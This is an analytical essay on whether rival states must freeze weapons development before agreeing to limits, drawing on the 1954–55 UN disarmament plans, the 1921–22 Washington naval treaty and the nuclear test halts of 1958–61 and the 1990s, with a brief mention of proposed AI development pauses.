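# Must a Freeze on Weapons Development Come Before an Arms-Limitation Agreement?

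## Freezes, limits and the possible orders between them

In arms control, rival states agree to restrict the weapons they develop, build or deploy. Such agreements take months or years to negotiate, and laboratories and factories can keep working in the meantime. People have therefore long disagreed about whether a freeze must come first. Some hold that rivals must stop developing a weapon before they can agree to limit it, which is called the freeze-first claim here. Others think a halt is unnecessary or removes the reason to bargain. Governments and campaigners have had this argument over nuclear tests and missiles, and it has returned with proposals to pause the development of artificial intelligence (AI) while states work out limits on it.

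### The terms

Suppose two states own 500 and 400 tanks, and both are building more. In a *freeze*, they halt further testing, production or deployment but scrap nothing, so the count stays at 500 and 400. A *moratorium* is a freeze that a government declares without a treaty, often alone and for a set time. For example, the larger state might announce that it will build no tanks for a year. A *limit* is an agreed ceiling on numbers or on characteristics such as weight. The ceiling may be above what the states own, at that level, or below it. A ceiling of 600 tanks each would let them build 100 and 200 more. A *reduction* is an agreed cut below existing levels, say to 300 each.

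*Verification* is how each state checks on the other, using means that range from satellite pictures of tank parks to inspectors at the factory gate. *Breakout* means leaving the commitment, openly or secretly, to gain a decisive advantage before the neighbour can respond. The neighbour's *response window* is the time it has to detect the breakout and respond. *Rebuild time* is how long a halted programme needs, once restarted, to regain or pass the level that matters to the rival state. A factory that kept its workers and tools may deliver tanks again within weeks, while one whose owners sold the machines may need years. A freeze with the same wording therefore protects the neighbour far better in the second case.

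*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in *FLOP* (floating-point operations, such as one addition or one multiplication). A *frontier AI model* is one at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached at the time. An *AI pause* is a freeze on developing more capable models, with existing models still in use.

### Four orders

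A halt and an agreement can follow one another in at least four ways.

| Order | What the tank factories do during the talks on limits | What takes effect first |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze before talks begin | Stand idle | The freeze, usually by declaration |
| Freeze as the first agreed step | Run until the agreement takes effect | The freeze, with limits or reductions to follow |
| Limits while development continues | Run, and may go on running beneath the ceiling | The limit |
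| Reductions first, freeze afterwards | Run | The cut in existing stocks, then a halt to new production |

"A freeze must come first" fits both of the top two rows but means something different in each. If the freeze comes before the talks, it is a condition for negotiating limits at all. If it is the first agreed step, weapons production continues during the talks and stops under the agreement they produce. The freeze resolution put to the US Congress in 1982 roughly followed this second order, with a mutual halt first and cuts afterward.

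The distinction determines what counts as evidence. If the two states sign a single document that stops production tomorrow and cuts stocks next year, they have agreed on reductions with no freeze in force. This contradicts the strict freeze-first claim, even though the freeze takes effect before the cuts. In an intermediate form, the states sign a separate freeze and only afterwards open talks on limits. The freeze is then in force during the second negotiation, but they had to complete the first without it.

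### The plans of 1954–55

Both superpowers once put a freeze first in their disarmament plans, in a United Nations subcommittee where the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada negotiated behind closed doors. In June 1954 the five were still far apart on what had to come first. Britain and France proposed to set up an international control organ, then to carry out half the cuts in conventional arms together with a ban on making nuclear weapons, and then to do the rest. The British minister Selwyn Lloyd told the House of Commons that before any of this, the parties had to agree on the weapons, the size of the cuts and the control organ's powers (Hansard, 1954). By his account, the Soviet representative thought it a waste of time to discuss details until the West accepted an immediate, unsupervised ban on the use of nuclear weapons. This was a true precondition for talks,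 though it concerned the use of weapons and not their development.

The Soviet position then changed several times within a few months (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965, *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*). In September 1954 the Soviet government agreed to negotiate on the basis of the Anglo-French plan. In February 1955 it again demanded the immediate destruction of all nuclear stocks, this time with a freeze of conventional forces and military budgets at their 1 January 1955 levels. By 18 March it had returned to the Anglo-French framework, and the Western and Soviet plans both began with a freeze on military forces and spending, followed by two stages of reductions.

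They still differed on the base period for the freeze and on whether it should cover armaments, as the Soviet side proposed. Both points mattered because a later base date lets a state keep whatever it has added since the earlier one, and a freeze on troops and budgets alone lets it replace old weapons with better ones. On 10 May 1955 the Soviet government gave way on the date and accepted 1954. It also accepted the Western ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million troops each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. The French delegate, Jules Moch, said it all looked too good to be true.

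The freeze never took effect. In the same proposal, the Soviet government conceded that a state could make nuclear weapons in secret, beyond the reach of any inspector. Premier Bulganin said the next day, "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control." The Western governments wanted inspectors in place before each stage began, with access to whatever installations their duties required, while the Soviet government wanted them to arrive as each stage began, with access to specified objects. In London the minister Anthony Nutting welcomed the Soviet move but told the Commons, in Hansard (1955), that he could not yet tell whether the control organ would have adequate powers. At a summit in Geneva in July, the Western leaders discussed inspection schemes but did not mention their spring proposals, and afterward the American delegate placed a "reservation" on all his government's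 earlier positions. The subcommittee broke off in October. That December a speaker at the United Nations' *First Committee, 807th Meeting* (1955) said that broad acceptance of force ceilings and staged disarmament had given way to controversy over how to supervise the elimination of nuclear weapons.

So the two sides had agreed on the order but still did not achieve a freeze. By March 1955, both plans made a freeze the first step in a programme whose later steps the diplomats were negotiating at the same time. Neither plan made a freeze a condition for further talks.

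### Reasons for and against

The usual argument for freezing first is that weapons develop faster than diplomats can negotiate limits on them. Lloyd admitted in the Commons in 1954 that a nuclear ban had become much harder to enforce than it would have been under the Baruch plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. By then there were more bombs and more bomb material to hide. But a freeze in 1946 would also have preserved an American nuclear monopoly, so the Soviet Union might have declined it.

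A fixed baseline also makes bargaining easier, since nobody can negotiate a one-third cut from a number that changes every month. This seems right, but diplomats can fix a baseline without halting production, by choosing a date to count from. When a member of parliament asked why the Anglo-French plan counted from 31 December 1953, the minister replied, in Hansard's *Disarmament Anglo-French Proposals*, that reductions must start from existing levels and that the two governments had picked a convenient recent date. The case for an actual halt is stronger for new kinds of weapon, because choosing a date does not hold them back.

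Finally, a halt shows intent, because the government gives something up. How much it shows depends on how long restarting would take, since a government that can restart in a fortnight has not given up very much.

However, a freeze locks in whatever inequality exists when it starts. If one state has 400 tanks and another has 500, the first may refuse a freeze for that reason alone, and the second may propose one for the same reason. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims that states pursue in arms talks: disarmament, stability and advantage. States seek advantage often enough that an offer to freeze from the side that is ahead is weak evidence of goodwill. People who care mainly about stability want to restrict weapons that reward striking first and permit weapons that help the defender, so they also object that a blanket freeze stops both.

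A freeze can also weaken a state's bargaining position by leaving it with one less thing to trade, and its rival may be content to let the talks drag on. This objection is strongest against a one-sided moratorium and weakest against a mutual freeze that either party can end quickly. But a mutual freeze must itself be negotiated and checked, as the 1955 quarrel over base dates and armaments illustrates.

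### Why checking is hard

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give the most developed account of why verification goes wrong. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, yet two rivals who both skipped an arms race could settle their disputes on the same terms and keep the money. Coe and Vaynman find the standard explanation, that each rival fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by allowing inspections. They argue that inspections are dangerous because inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also learn how to attack it.

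In their model one state might arm and the other watches it. In each period the arming state can pay a cost *k* for an attempt that succeeds with probability *λ*; if the attempt fails, the watcher detects it with probability *τ*. Abstaining saves both sides the cost of arming and conflict. Call that saving *S*: it is the most the watcher can offer as a reward, and the watcher withdraws the reward on discovering an attempt. Let *G* be what the arming state gains from success compared with being caught and punished, and *δ* the weight both states give to the next period. The arming state can be trusted only if

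δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the attempt succeeds and becomes obvious or because it fails and the watcher notices. As an invented example, if *δ* is roughly 1, *S* = 2, *G* = 10 and *k* = 0.2, the watcher must catch at least a third of failed attempts when an attempt has a 10% chance of success. When the chance is 20%, the watcher must catch at least 87.5% of them, so a programme that can come back quickly needs much closer watching.

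Sometimes spies and satellites can do this on their own, and the rivals can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the arming state has to admit inspectors, which raises *τ* but also improves the watcher's prospects if it chooses to attack or to build up its own forces. No deal is possible when the openness needed to reassure the watcher exceeds what the arming state can safely allow. The gap between the two tends to be widest for weapons that are small, quick to make or easily mistaken for civilian goods, and for sites that hold other secrets.

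Coe and Vaynman show that if openness carried no military risk, a deal would always be available, however fast the other side could arm. With perfect monitoring, the monitoring state would learn of a breakout at once and be no worse off than with no deal. This result depends on the assumption that inspectors with enough access can detect any cheating, which is more plausible for battleships than for small laboratories.

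The first evidence comes from Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that both hid the programmes and guarded him. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count, but failed to limit armies or aircraft. The British Admiralty objected to inspection because it might expose stocks that had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". In the 1980s, American negotiators first proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised that they could not accept the same at home.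 They reached the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles after narrowing the demand and finding a sensor that could tell banned missiles from permitted ones without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

A comparison in the article's online appendix comes closest to the question of whether a freeze must come first. In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at current levels, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately disliked the idea of Soviet inspectors in American plants. Coe and Vaynman argue that SALT I, the strategic arms agreement of 1972 (the appendix misdates it to 1979), succeeded because satellites could by then count silos and submarines, and the negotiators limited those instead of the missiles inside them. On this reading, the freeze failed and the limit succeeded because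 of what each side could observe. Their own footnote weakens the comparison, because a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, giving it grounds to refuse even if satellites could have monitored the freeze perfectly.

The theory seems to me least vulnerable where officials wrote down their fears, as the Admiralty did. The Soviet record is thinner.

The evidence for the theory is strongest where officials recorded such fears at the time, and weaker for Soviet decisions, since fewer internal documents are available. Coe and Vaynman also point out that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure covers all arming in the races where the problem appeared, not just the arming it caused.

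The theory poses a problem for the claim that a freeze must come first. A freeze is itself an agreement that somebody must verify, so rivals who start with one face the inspection problem before they have agreed on anything else. How much this matters depends on which activity is frozen. Outsiders can see that a shipyard is idle, but verifying a halt to laboratory work may require the access that states refuse to give.

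### What a case can prove

The strict claim is that countries *cannot* agree to limit or reduce a weapon unless a freeze on it is already in force. A single treaty refutes this if the parties were still developing or building the weapon when they signed. A pause in some other weapon does not count as a freeze, and neither does a signed freeze that had not yet taken effect.

It is harder to tell whether a freeze helps. A treaty that follows a freeze might have been reached anyway, and a freeze that produces no treaty may still have kept matters from getting worse. Ideally, one would compare negotiations that differed only in whether there was a freeze, but few such pairs exist. Better relations between two governments can also produce both a freeze and a treaty, even if the freeze did not contribute to the treaty. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used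 arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the international system. If so, some of their agreements may have had little to do with whether they froze weapons development before or after negotiating.

Case selection is another problem. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, looks beyond the technical problem of proving compliance to why adversaries do or do not negotiate in the first place. Rivals who negotiate at all are already unusual. If a demand for a prior freeze, or the lack of one, kept others from negotiating, there is no treaty to study. Counting successful treaties therefore reveals little about how often either approach fails. It is more useful to examine what the parties in each case actually halted, what the other side could see of it, and how fast the halted work could have resumed.

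## Warships: the Washington conference of 1921–22

In 1916 the US Congress approved ten battleships and six battle cruisers, which are about as large as battleships but faster and less heavily armoured. Both types are *capital ships*, the biggest gun-armed warships, and navies measured their strength in them. At the end of 1920 American yards were still building these ships, Japan also had a large building programme, and Britain had the biggest existing fleet. Fourteen months later the three governments signed a treaty that cut all three fleets.

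### Borah's two proposals

In December 1920 Senator William Borah of Idaho proposed that the United States negotiate with Britain and Japan to halve naval building for five years. Japan had recently refused to be bound by League of Nations disarmament plans while the United States, which was outside the League, proposed to double its naval spending. The Harvard Crimson's *Practical Disarmament* (1920) welcomed Borah's resolution as an answer to Japan's objection. Japan's objection was that the United States had to be restricted too, which is a weaker demand than that it stop building first. The navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, said in the Hawera & Normanby Star's *Mr Daniels Wants Programme Completed* (1920) that "we must continue building" until a world agreement had operated long enough to prove itself.

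Borah's second proposal, a resolution of January 1921 printed in the Congressional Record (1921), asked the Senate's naval committee whether it would be sound policy to suspend the building programme for six months. The pause would allow time to study what a modern navy needed after the war and to take advantage of any possible agreement on reductions. Borah told the Senate that Britain had already suspended its own programme for six months. The Senate agreed to the inquiry, which did not commit anyone to a halt.

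The navy's senior advisory body, the General Board, called the suspension "neither necessary nor advisable", according to the newspaper report *U. S. Told to Proceed with Sea Power Plan*. It attributed the British pause to Britain's large lead in ships and its poor finances. Most of the committee agreed that a suspension would put the country at a disadvantage. Senator William King of Utah dissented, arguing that continued building would put "great, if not insuperable, obstacles" in the way of an international agreement, as *Sen. King Opposes More Battleships* reported that February. His argument comes close to the claim that a freeze must come first, but even King wanted to finish six of the ships and suspend work on eleven.

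Congress supported negotiations but refused to pause construction first. In February 1921 the House defeated an amendment that would have withheld building money until the president-elect, Warren Harding, called a disarmament conference. In April it voted down every disarmament proposal before passing a naval bill worth $396 million, according to the Evening Post's *U.S. Appropriations* (1921). Yet in May the Senate unanimously asked the president to invite Britain and Japan to talks, and the House followed by 330 votes to 4. In London a member of parliament asked the prime minister, Lloyd George, to stop spending on new warships until the result of the talks was known. He replied that no invitation had yet arrived, according to Hansard (1921).

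### Hughes's offer

The conference opened in Washington on 12 November 1921. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, read out a list of ships to scrap, though the delegates had expected pleasantries. The speech and the full plan are in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*. Hughes reasoned that each building programme leads a rival to start another, so rules for conducting the naval race would not work and the race had to end. He added that no navy should have to make the sacrifice alone.

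Under the plan, all three powers would first abandon their capital-ship programmes. The United States had spent over $330 million on the fifteen unfinished ships it would scrap, and some were more than 80% complete. Each navy would then scrap some of its older ships.

Hughes used existing strength to decide how much each power could keep, and he counted the work already done on unfinished ships. This suited the United States, which had the most tonnage under construction. His plan also called for a "naval holiday" of at least ten years, during which nobody would build new capital ships. After that, each power could replace aging ships, up to a fixed total tonnage and with no single ship above 35,000 tons.

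| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ships to scrap or cancel | 15 | 4 | 7, plus 8 planned |
| Older ships to scrap | 15 | 19 | 10 |
| Capital ships kept under Hughes's plan | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| Later ceiling in Hughes's plan (tons) | 500,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| Later ceiling in the treaty (tons) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |

Both sets of ceilings are in the ratio 5:5:3. By The Tampa Times's count, the plan would have disposed of about 1.88 million tons of shipping in total. The limits for France and Italy, whose navies the war had left in an unusual state, were set later at 175,000 tons each.

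In return for Japan's smaller share, its chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, asked the United States and Britain not to strengthen their forward bases in the western Pacific. Without stronger bases, their larger fleets would struggle to fight near Japan. Hughes agreed, partly because he believed Congress would never pay for such bases in peacetime, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. The resulting article froze fortifications in listed Pacific territories as they stood on the day of signing. So the treaty contained a freeze, but the parties negotiated it together with the cuts.

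### The dispute over the *Mutsu*

Existing strength was hard to count when a ship was nearly finished. Hughes listed the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* as "launched", meaning afloat but unfinished, and put it among the ships to scrap. The Japanese considered it finished, and public feeling about it was intense. In December Kato accepted the ratio but pleaded to keep the *Mutsu*. Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, gave way on condition that the ratio stayed the same and that Japan scrapped older tonnage to compensate.

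Japan gave up the older *Settsu* for a much more powerful ship and still had ten. To restore the balance, the American and British navies needed new ships too. The treaty (printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922) allowed the United States to finish two battleships of the *West Virginia* class and required it to scrap two older ones of 20,000 tons each, which raised its total from 500,650 tons to 525,850. Britain could build two new ships of up to 35,000 tons each and had to scrap four old ones when the new ones were complete, which lowered its total from 580,450 tons to 558,950. The negotiators also raised all three long-term ceilings by 5%.

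An argument over whether one ship was finished therefore added five modern battleships to the fleets Hughes had proposed. The number of ships did not rise, and Britain's fell by two, but the average ship became newer and stronger.

An earlier freeze might have eased this dispute a little. If all three countries had stopped building in January 1921, the *Mutsu* would have been further from completion and Japan would have had a weaker case for keeping it. But the governments would still have had to decide how to count half-built ships, and the United States, which had fifteen, would have had the most to argue about.

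### When the building stopped

American construction continued through the conference. A yard at Newport News launched the *West Virginia* on 19 November, a week after Hughes had proposed to scrap it. The treaty that the five powers signed on 6 February 1922 still described that ship and a sister as "now under construction". The American navy stopped work on its condemned ships two days later. The legal duty to dispose of them began only in August 1923, when the treaty came into force.

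Britain had paused its building by January 1921, if Borah was right, but by November it had four very large new ships on order. The naval history website Navy General Board reports a consensus among historians that the government formalised these orders a few weeks before the conference purely as bargaining chips, and that the Treasury never meant to pay for the ships. On this account, Britain, the only power that had paused, ended its pause to strengthen its bargaining position.

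The United States, Britain and Japan had no freeze in force when they agreed to the cuts. When Hughes demanded that competition "end now," he was asking for a halt as part of an agreement rather than before it, and the same agreement would require the ships on his list to be destroyed. Countries can therefore agree to limit arms while production continues, which refutes the strict claim that a freeze must come first.

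### Seeing the ships, and rebuilding them

The treaty did not provide for inspectors. A battleship of more than 30,000 tons took years to build in a shipyard, usually near a town, and a foreign naval attaché could hardly miss it. The parties also promised to tell one another when they authorised a replacement ship, laid its keel (the first step in construction) and finished it, and to report its displacement, length, beam and draught. A false displacement would have been harder to detect than an extra ship, though rivals could check it against the ship's dimensions.

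Scrapping was just as visible. Under the rules in Foreign Relations of the United States, a navy had six months to make a condemned ship unfit for war by removing the guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and either the side armour or the engines. Within eighteen months it had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it into a target. The one large exception was that each power could turn two condemned hulls into aircraft carriers.

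Because the ships were gone, a government that changed its mind had to build new ones from the keel up. The treaty let a navy lay down a replacement seventeen years after the old ship's completion and bring it into service after twenty, so the drafters evidently allowed about three years for construction. The American programme had gone more slowly. Five years after Congress approved it, only one of its sixteen ships was finished. Hughes's original plan would also have banned making hull sections, engines and guns in advance, so that a navy could not save time by stockpiling parts, but the final treaty left this ban out.

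Borah's six-month suspension would have given rivals much less protection than the treaty did. The yards would have kept all or most of their workers, along with hulls that were 60 or 80% complete, so the United States could have resumed work almost at once. The treaty was reassuring because it required the ships to be destroyed, and it is hard to imagine Congress agreeing to that before Britain and Japan had agreed to do the same.

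A party could leave the treaty openly, but only with two years' notice and not before the end of 1936. If building a new battleship then took three years, the other parties would have about five years' warning, which is long by the standards of almost any later weapon.

### Cruisers and submarines

Hughes also proposed ceilings on smaller warships, but the conference did not adopt them. The United States and Britain would each have been allowed up to 450,000 tons of cruisers, destroyers and similar ships and 90,000 tons of submarines, and Japan three-fifths of those amounts. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each and their guns to 8 inches, but it did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have, and it set no ceiling on submarines. The American proposal had left out naval aircraft because its planners thought it impracticable to limit them when navies could easily adapt commercial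 aircraft.

Governments soon put money into the ships they could still build freely. In 1924 the US House passed a bill to spend about $150 million on eight cruisers and work on six old battleships, Time reported. Five years later President Coolidge conceded that the navy might need fifteen more cruisers and an aircraft carrier, for $274 million, but he did not want to begin them all within three years. The Senate insisted on the three-year limit by 68 votes to 12, according to Time. The $274 million was not far below what the country had spent on its fifteen unfinished capital ships by 1921.

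The powers did not extend the limits to cruisers until the London Naval Treaty of 1930. A conference in Geneva had failed in 1927, and Hall (1982), in an Oxford thesis, describes Anglo-American relations as reaching their lowest point afterwards. The US Senate approved the London treaty by 58 votes to 9, after rejecting a reservation that would have let the country choose its cruisers' guns regardless of the treaty (*Naval Pact*).

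Some in the United States blamed the treaty system for weakening the navy. The U.S. Senate's *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944* argues that after the treaty, a slogan about leading the way to disarmament by example made the country complacent while the fleet deteriorated. The treaty probably does not deserve most of the blame, since Congress also declined to pay for ships the limits allowed.

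Japan ended the system as the treaty allowed, by giving notice in December 1934 after it failed to win naval equality with Britain and the United States. The limits on battleships expired at the end of 1936. By then the holiday in battleship construction had lasted about fifteen years, apart from the agreed exceptions.

### The unfinished ships as a bargaining chip

According to one argument, Hughes could offer to scrap fifteen new ships because Congress had refused to suspend their construction. American officials later made a similar argument about nuclear missiles. The argument has some merit. Japan and Britain had good reason to want those ships gone. The British foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, feared that a failed conference would draw Britain into a global arms race, according to a telegram cited in Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy*. If Britain did order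 four capital ships merely to have something to cancel, its government clearly believed that new ships could be useful as bargaining chips.

One objection to the stronger claim, that building had to continue right up to the signing, is that a suspended ship can still be traded. If the yards had stopped for six months in 1921, Hughes could still have offered the same fifteen hulls in November, as long as Japan and Britain believed work would otherwise restart. He would have lost the bargaining chip only if the United States had already scrapped the ships or Congress had lost the will to finish them.

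The other is that this will was already in doubt. Taxpayers in all three countries wanted relief, and Congress might never have paid to complete the 1916 programme. If so, Hughes may have traded away ships that his country would not have finished, much as he gave up bases that it would not have built. Cost alone gave each government a reason to sign. The unfinished ships probably helped Hughes get the ratio he wanted, but there is weaker evidence that he needed them to get a treaty at all.

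## Nuclear tests: the halts of 1958–61 and the 1990s

The naval powers kept building until they had a treaty, but governments twice stopped nuclear tests before trying to agree on a permanent ban. The halt of 1958 collapsed after three years, and the Soviet Union then set off the largest man-made explosion in history. The halts of the early 1990s were followed by a treaty that has never entered into force, though almost every state observes it.

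A test halt is a narrow freeze. It prevents weapon designers from exploding a new warhead to see whether it works, but factories can still build proven designs and laboratories can still prepare the next test.

### The rush before the halt

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was ending its nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, points out that the timing suited the Soviets well, because their scientists had just finished a series of tests and an American series, Hardtack I, was about to start in the Pacific. President Eisenhower complained to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the promise to stop appeared in bold headlines while the right to resume testing appeared in small type.

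Eisenhower went ahead with Hardtack I and told the Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw the American weapons laboratories, to add tests to the series. He was considering a pause afterwards and wanted the laboratories to have as much data as possible. On 22 August he offered to stop testing from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were to open in Geneva. Both sides then rushed to test before the deadline, and Eisenhower later remarked that there had been "more testing than thinking". The United States ran a further series, Hardtack II. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more on 1 and 3 November, after the American halt had begun, which Eisenhower chose to disregard.

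Eisenhower's advisers disagreed over who would gain from a halt to testing. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, estimated that the United States was ahead in several respects, such as the explosive power it could get from a warhead of a given weight, and that the Soviet Union would narrow the gap if testing continued. But he expected a halt to cut off American programmes too, and he opposed one unless it came with wider measures and a working control system. James Killian, the president's science adviser, thought a pause would favour the country that was ahead.

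McDonnell finds it puzzling that the Soviet Union proposed a halt that would preserve an American lead, though the Soviets did win credit for proposing it. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned that by insisting on its freedom to test, the United States was shielding the Soviet side from pressure to accept American proposals.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

The Geneva talks soon centered on how to verify a ban on underground tests. A nuclear explosion in the air releases radioactive debris, which the wind carries across borders and aircraft can collect. An explosion deep in rock may leak nothing, so outsiders have to rely on seismographs, which record ground shaking. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. The two produce different mixtures of waves, which seismologists can tell apart when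 the signal is strong. A weak signal may show only that the ground shook, and then inspectors have to visit the site.

American experts at first expected a network of seismic stations to detect explosions down to about 5 kilotons, the equivalent of 5,000 tons of TNT. Hardtack II included underground tests to check this. In January 1959 Killian told Eisenhower that the threshold was nearer 20 kilotons, more than the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Eisenhower concluded that a treaty would need far more stations or would have to exclude weapons of up to 20 kilotons. A month later the State Department official Douglas Dillon said that the government might never have started negotiating a treaty if it had known these results the previous summer. He added that its tactics were now meant to keep the United States from being blamed for failure.

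Even so, the two sides moved closer while the halt lasted. In April 1959 the United States proposed banning only atmospheric tests for the time being. Khrushchev called this "deceptive to the world", but ten days later he offered to admit a fixed number of inspections a year. In February 1960 Eisenhower proposed banning atmospheric tests and underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, roughly the level at which seismographs alone could identify an explosion. Khrushchev accepted the outline the next month, provided that both sides also stopped smaller tests for four or five years without verification. Eisenhower agreed to two years. They had not yet settled the number of inspections when, in May, Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane and a summit in Paris broke up.

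By then the halt had little formal basis. It had expired at the end of 1959, and Eisenhower held that the United States was free to test but would go on abstaining. He had also approved experiments with a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT, far too small for any foreign seismograph to detect. McDonnell's view is that these tests violated at least the spirit of the halt. France, which had made no promise to refrain from testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

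### The Soviet resumption of September 1961

American officials worried increasingly about secret Soviet tests, though they had no proof of any. An intelligence estimate of April 1961 called such tests unlikely because exposure would have hurt the Soviet Union politically. But Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff argued in May that while the United States gained little by testing, the longer it abstained, the greater the risk that the Soviet Union would test in secret and pull ahead.

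In June the new president, John F. Kennedy, met Khrushchev in Vienna. Khrushchev threatened Western access to Berlin and refused to allow more than three inspections a year. Kennedy then told congressional leaders that the main question was how to leave the negotiations so that the Soviet side would seem to be at fault. In July his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recommended preparing to test again. The Soviet government resumed testing first, announcing its decision on 30 August and carrying out a test two days later.

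The Soviet Union carried out more than 40 tests that autumn, according to Realtime1960s' *Kennedy Orders Atmospheric Nuclear Tests Resumed*, though later lists give more than 50. The largest, on 30 October, released about 50 megatons, over 3,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

The United States answered on 15 September with an underground series called Nougat. Staff had put the series together at short notice and with poor instruments, and historians cited by McDonnell doubt that it had much scientific value. In an address on 2 March 1962, Kennedy said that atmospheric tests would begin in the Pacific in late April (summarised in Westinghouse Broadcasting Company, *John F. Kennedy on resuming nuclear testing in the atmosphere*, 1962). The first took place on 25 April, nearly eight months after the Soviet resumption.

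Soviet engineers must have been preparing for months, which broke no promise because the halt covered only explosions. The inspectors under discussion in Geneva would have visited the sites of suspicious tremors, so they would probably have missed preparations for a test series. A state relying on a test halt therefore needed to know how ready its rival's test sites were, as well as whether anything had exploded. The delay did the United States limited harm, because the country had started with a lead and turning test results into deployed weapons takes years.

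The 1958–61 halt supports the case for freezing first because it stopped the fallout from American, British and Soviet tests for almost three years and gave the negotiators time to narrow their differences. It did not solve the inspection problem, which they would have faced even if testing had continued. It also gave critics in Washington a new argument, that the Soviet Union might be cheating in every month without a verified treaty.

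### The partial treaty of 1963

Kennedy tried to use the coming tests as leverage, offering to hold off if Khrushchev signed a fully effective ban with inspections, according to NZPA-Reuter's *"Test Or Treaty" Offer*. Kennedy's *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection* (1962) specified an international organisation that would run seismic stations and could make a limited number of on-site inspections. Khrushchev did not sign, and both countries tested heavily through 1962.

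After the Cuban missile crisis that October, Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year and three automatic seismic stations. In April 1963 the United States and Britain proposed seven of each. Neither side would move further, according to an internal history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968).

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He gave up little, because both sides had finished their atmospheric series by the end of 1962, American scientists were still testing underground, and he could reverse the decision if the Soviet Union tested. But the promise made the existing pause a declared moratorium, and it covered the tests each side could most easily detect from outside. On 2 July Khrushchev agreed to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space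 and under water, which was close to what he had rejected in 1959. The negotiators in Moscow finished in less than two weeks, and their governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

The negotiators left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty because they could not agree on inspections. After the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union withdrew its offer of two or three inspections. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, and all the later tests were meant to be underground.

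This treaty does not clearly support either side of the argument. Neither superpower had halted weapons development, so they evidently did not need a general freeze to reach agreement. But a pause in atmospheric tests was in force when they signed, though only one side had declared it. That pledge may have helped Khrushchev to accept a partial ban, but the treaty also avoided the inspection problem, which negotiators had failed to solve for five years, by covering only the tests that they could check without inspectors.

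### Why Washington refused another moratorium

Several non-nuclear states proposed that the superpowers stop testing underground while they negotiated. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history, the United States had considered any such informal halt unacceptable since the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. Kennedy explained why in his March 1962 address, arguing that an open society cannot keep its best scientists and laboratories on standby for tests that may never take place, while a secretive government can prepare its tests as it negotiates. If he was right, the United States would need longer than the Soviet Union to rebuild its testing program after a halt, even if the halt bound both equally.

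By 1965 better instruments had weakened the technical case for many inspections. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that three inspections a year could now detect as much as seven could have in 1963. Its director, William Foster, proposed several possible treaties. Under one, a state could demand to inspect the site of a suspicious event and could withdraw from the treaty if the other side refused. Another required no inspections and banned only tests above magnitude 4.5. Above that threshold, the proposed seismic system would leave about nine events unidentified in an average year.

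The agency thought that any tests that escaped detection would normally be too small to affect the strategic balance. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the armed services, believed that the Soviet Union could learn enough from such tests to shift the balance in its favour. They thought a few inspections would make little difference, because nobody would know that there was anything to inspect.

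In 1974 the superpowers agreed to another limit without a prior freeze. They signed a treaty that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, while both continued testing.

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev began another testing halt on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He extended it several times, but the United States kept testing. The Reagan administration said it needed tests to keep its weapons modern and reliable, and doubted it could verify a ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 without any new agreement on tests. One useful by-product of the halt was that in 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismographs near the main Soviet test site.

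### The halts of the 1990s

A few years later the Cold War was over, and the superpowers had much less reason to develop new warheads. In the last Soviet test, on 24 October 1990, engineers set off eight charges in the Arctic with a combined yield of 70 kilotons (Comănescu, 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*). Gorbachev declared a moratorium a year later, and Russia kept it. In the United States, Congress imposed the halt over President George H. W. Bush's objections. Its 1992 law stopped tests for nine months, permitted a small number after that, and banned them from late 1996 unless another state tested. President Clinton carried out none of the permitted tests.

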